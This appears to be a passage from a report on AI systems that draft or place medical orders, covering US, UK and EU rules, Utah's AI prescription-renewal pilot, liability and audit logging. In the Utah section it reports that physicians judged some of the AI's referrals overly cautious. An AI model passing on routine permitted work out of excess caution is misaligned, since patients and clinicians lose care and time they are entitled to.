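The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the ordering practitioner to date, time and authenticate an order "promptly." Another practitioner responsible for the patient can do this instead if state law and hospital rules allow it. The person who signs an AI-drafted order may therefore not have been at the visit.

The rule also covers spoken orders, which staff may carry out before anyone signs them, so requiring a signature "promptly" doesn't guarantee a review before the order takes effect. An EHR that holds a pended order until a clinician signs it is stricter than the rule.

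Hospitals may also use electronic standing orders, which tell staff to take a set action for any patient who meets certain conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires hospitals to base them on recognized guidelines and review them regularly, and a practitioner must still authenticate each order. A false diagnosis in a patient's record seems to have triggered a needless check in London. If a hospital let an agent start standing orders, the same could happen there, and the practitioner might not see the order until afterwards.

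These conditions apply to hospitals, and states add their own rules. Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to review the records the AI creates.

### When American law treats the software as a device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance reissued on January 29, explains when software that advises clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a device. It must meet four criteria:

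1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as the patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a clinician recommendations without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't rely mainly on the software.

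Several of the guidance's examples involve orders or referrals.

| Software | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Lists possible orders for an adult with pneumonia symptoms | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Warns that a test order is redundant | Not a device, on the same condition |
| Recommends one pathway for chronic low back pain, such as referral to a spine surgeon | FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements |
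| Does the same for acute back pain after an injury | Device |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without adequately disclosing what it considered | Device |

None of the examples is a language model that drafts orders from a conversation. If such a tool only writes down what the doctor decided, it may not be making a recommendation. But when it fills in a reason or a side of the body from the patient's history, it is suggesting something the doctor never said. An agent that places active orders fits the criteria even less well, because no clinician reviews the basis for an order before it takes effect.

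A drafting assistant also usually offers one completed order instead of a list of options. The FDA is lenient about single recommendations if only one option is clinically appropriate, but the National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge this.

The FDA guidance discusses automation bias and treats the level of automation as relevant to the fourth criterion. Yet a product can meet that criterion by giving clinicians the information and time they need to review. The physicians who edited AI-drafted messages had the whole text in front of them and still missed most of the errors. The FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. A useful test for an order-drafting tool would mix wrong orders with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones clinicians signed.

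### Device rules in Britain and the European Union

The company behind Annie, the tool that put false diagnoses in the London patient's record, had registered it with the British regulator as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, which also includes bandages and examination lights. Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of AI tools in this class before anyone acts on it or enters it in the record. The NHS described the person who checked Annie's entry as a medical summariser, a job that doesn't necessarily require clinical training.

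Class IIa, which has stricter controls, could apply if clinicians rely on a tool's output to decide on care. The classification depends on the tool's intended purpose and the level of clinical risk. Brendan Delaney, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, told Nolan that software gains a medical purpose when it summarizes a conversation instead of just recording it. He said most such tools were in Class I and that some companies were "scrambling" to move up. Anima was seeking Class IIa registration in July 2025. A tool that drafts an order affects care more directly than one that writes a summary, so the case for putting it in Class IIa seems stronger.

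In June 2025, NHS England warned GPs and hospitals about unapproved AI scribes. According to Nolan, it wrote in its email that software below the minimum standards could endanger patients and that some uses could breach data protection rules.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, and override that output. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. As of December 2026, these requirements don't yet bind device makers. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2027 as the start date for medical devices, and the European Commission later proposed delaying it to August 2028.

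### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to start renewing prescriptions through an AI chatbot. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah waived its requirements for the pilot and the FDA signaled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot is a rare official plan for removing a doctor's approval in stages, though it doesn't cover tests, scans or operations.

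The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) sets out the stages.

| Phase | When a physician reviews the AI's decision |
|---|---|
| One | Before each renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Soon after the AI issues the renewal |
| Three | In a random sample of cases |

The AI can renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex cases to a physician.

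Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, so physicians were approving every renewal. It also describes phase two differently, with physicians checking only 10% of cases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the office can grant up to two 12-month extensions.

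The state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives percentages that work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

- The AI recommended 720 renewals. The reviewing physician agreed with about 655 and wanted more information for the other 65.
- The AI passed 280 requests to a physician, who considered about 193 of these referrals appropriate and 87 overly cautious.

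A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, up from 91% after the first review. Because renewals the first physician approved didn't get a second review, this step could raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer test would also have a second physician review some of the approved renewals and count how many they would have stopped.

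Both physicians also judged each renewal using information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to record a side effect, both could approve the renewal without knowing about it. According to slides from the State of Utah, physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. The comparison is sensible, but it doesn't rule out errors in the information they all received. Both physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

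About three months into the Doctronic pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office didn't yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

Doctronic could originally seek to enter phase two after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state later changed this to 250 for each group of medicines. Even if physicians found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. A second company, Legion, must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of that standard, though the two companies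 may not count disagreements in the same way.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, asking the state to suspend the pilot and arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused, mainly because a physician was reviewing every decision. This review answers the concern about phase one, but not about the later phases, when a patient could receive the medicine before any physician has looked at the case.

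Utah has since gone further, approving three more pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). In another pilot, an AI from Nolla Health may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, but two physicians must approve each of its first prescriptions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes five pilots in its answers to the public, and none of them includes ordering scans or operations. The office says it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, so operations would be among the last things it tested. A prescription renewal also continues a treatment that a doctor has already chosen, while an order for a new scan doesn't rest on an earlier decision. Good results in Utah would therefore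 be weak evidence that an agent could safely order scans.

### Who should answer for a wrong order?

If a doctor signs an AI-drafted order for an MRI of the wrong knee, a patient harmed by the error would usually pursue a claim against the doctor first, because the doctor's name is on the order. An American hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs, so it may have to pay as well. It is harder to say whether the hospital or the developer should also answer for its own part in the error.

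One argument for sharing responsibility is that a doctor can change an order but can't change the design that makes its errors easy to miss. The developer decides whether the assistant may guess a side of the body that nobody mentioned. The hospital decides whether the screen shows the source of each detail and how much time its doctors have to check.

But the doctor was in the room and may be the only person who knows which knee hurt. If the order form left the side blank and the doctor chose the wrong one, the software would be hard to blame. A fair rule would therefore depend on how the error happened.

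Developers can also see patterns that doctors can't. Suppose one AI-drafted order in 50,000 causes serious harm. A doctor who signs 10,000 a year would sign a harmful one about once in five years and might reasonably see it as bad luck. A developer whose tool drafts 100 million a year would have about 2,000 harmful orders in that time. If the developer had to pay for some of them, it would have a strong reason to find the common cause.

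It might also protect itself by adding warnings to every order, which doctors would soon ignore. Another objection is that doctors would check less carefully if somebody else shared liability for mistakes. This is possible, but the studies of missed errors can't settle it because most were simulations in which no doctor risked a lawsuit. Legal risk can also lead doctors to follow up AI findings they doubt, as two radiologists in the aneurysm study said.

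In the later phases of Utah's pilots, the AI will decide on a renewal alone, but a Doctronic physician will still be the listed prescriber, according to an expert quoted by Drug Topics (2026). The expert said Doctronic accepts that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes. The state's reasoning is that physicians set the protocol the AI follows. It is fair to hold physicians responsible for a bad protocol, but they cannot stop an individual error in a case they never see.

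The arrangement does give patients someone to hold accountable. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserves patients' legal remedies and makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its system. The state also requires companies in its pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure, and forbids them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

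According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford argued in a commentary that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The State of Utah lists changes to the pilot's terms "to clarify liability" among its later improvements. Hospitals that buy order-drafting tools could settle this in advance by specifying in the contract who pays for which kinds of error.

### How wrong orders are counted

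Fault is hard to assign if nobody records that an AI assistant was involved. The London case was recorded as "human error," and an incident form that allows only one cause would leave out the AI's false summary. A better form would have separate fields for where the error began and which checks missed it.

Device rules also affect how much harm gets reported. American manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to medical devices, but those requirements don't apply to an order-drafting tool that isn't legally a device. Harm from the tools that face the least scrutiny before sale may therefore be reported least.

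Health care providers can also report AI errors through ECRI's expanded network (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). But a doctor who signed an AI-drafted order for the wrong knee may remember the mistake as their own and not think to report the AI.

Utah requires more of the companies in its pilots. Doctronic must report monthly how often physicians agree with its AI, along with complaints and any harm it learns of. In the pilots where AI can start a treatment, companies must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then resume reviewing every case. The state also receives the number of requests, so it can calculate rates, which voluntary reports alone don't allow.

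### What an audit log must keep

Medicare rules require orders to have a date, a time and a practitioner's authentication, all of which a hospital can supply from the final order alone. For the MRI of the wrong knee, that record would show only that a doctor had ordered a scan of that knee.

To trace the error, an investigator would need several other items:

| Item | Invented example | What the investigator learns |
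|---|---|---|
| Source | The doctor said "that knee"; an old X-ray was of the right knee | The doctor never named a side |
| Unedited draft | Side: right | The assistant supplied the side |
| Review screen | No source shown beside the order | The doctor had no sign that it was a guess |
| Final order and edits | Side: right, unchanged, signed after two seconds | The doctor probably didn't check it |
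| Software version and settings | Guessing from earlier scans switched on | Other patients may be affected |

Different errors can lead to the same final order. If the draft was for the left knee and the doctor changed it to the right, the error was the doctor's. If the recording clearly contained "left" but the transcript contained "right," the error began with the speech-recognition software. An investigator would need both the draft and the source to tell these cases apart.

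For an agent, the log also needs to include each tool call and the health record system's response. If a patient has two CT scans booked, those entries would show whether the agent resent the order after a time-out or a nurse placed the second one.

Keeping all this puts patients' privacy at risk, because recordings of visits contain private details that have nothing to do with the order. If a clinic kept only the transcript lines that the assistant linked to each order, it could lose the sentence that shows the order was wrong, because the assistant chooses those lines. The clinic could instead restrict access to the full recording and delete it after a set period. That period would have to be longer than the wait for the procedure, since a patient may not discover the error until the day of the scan.
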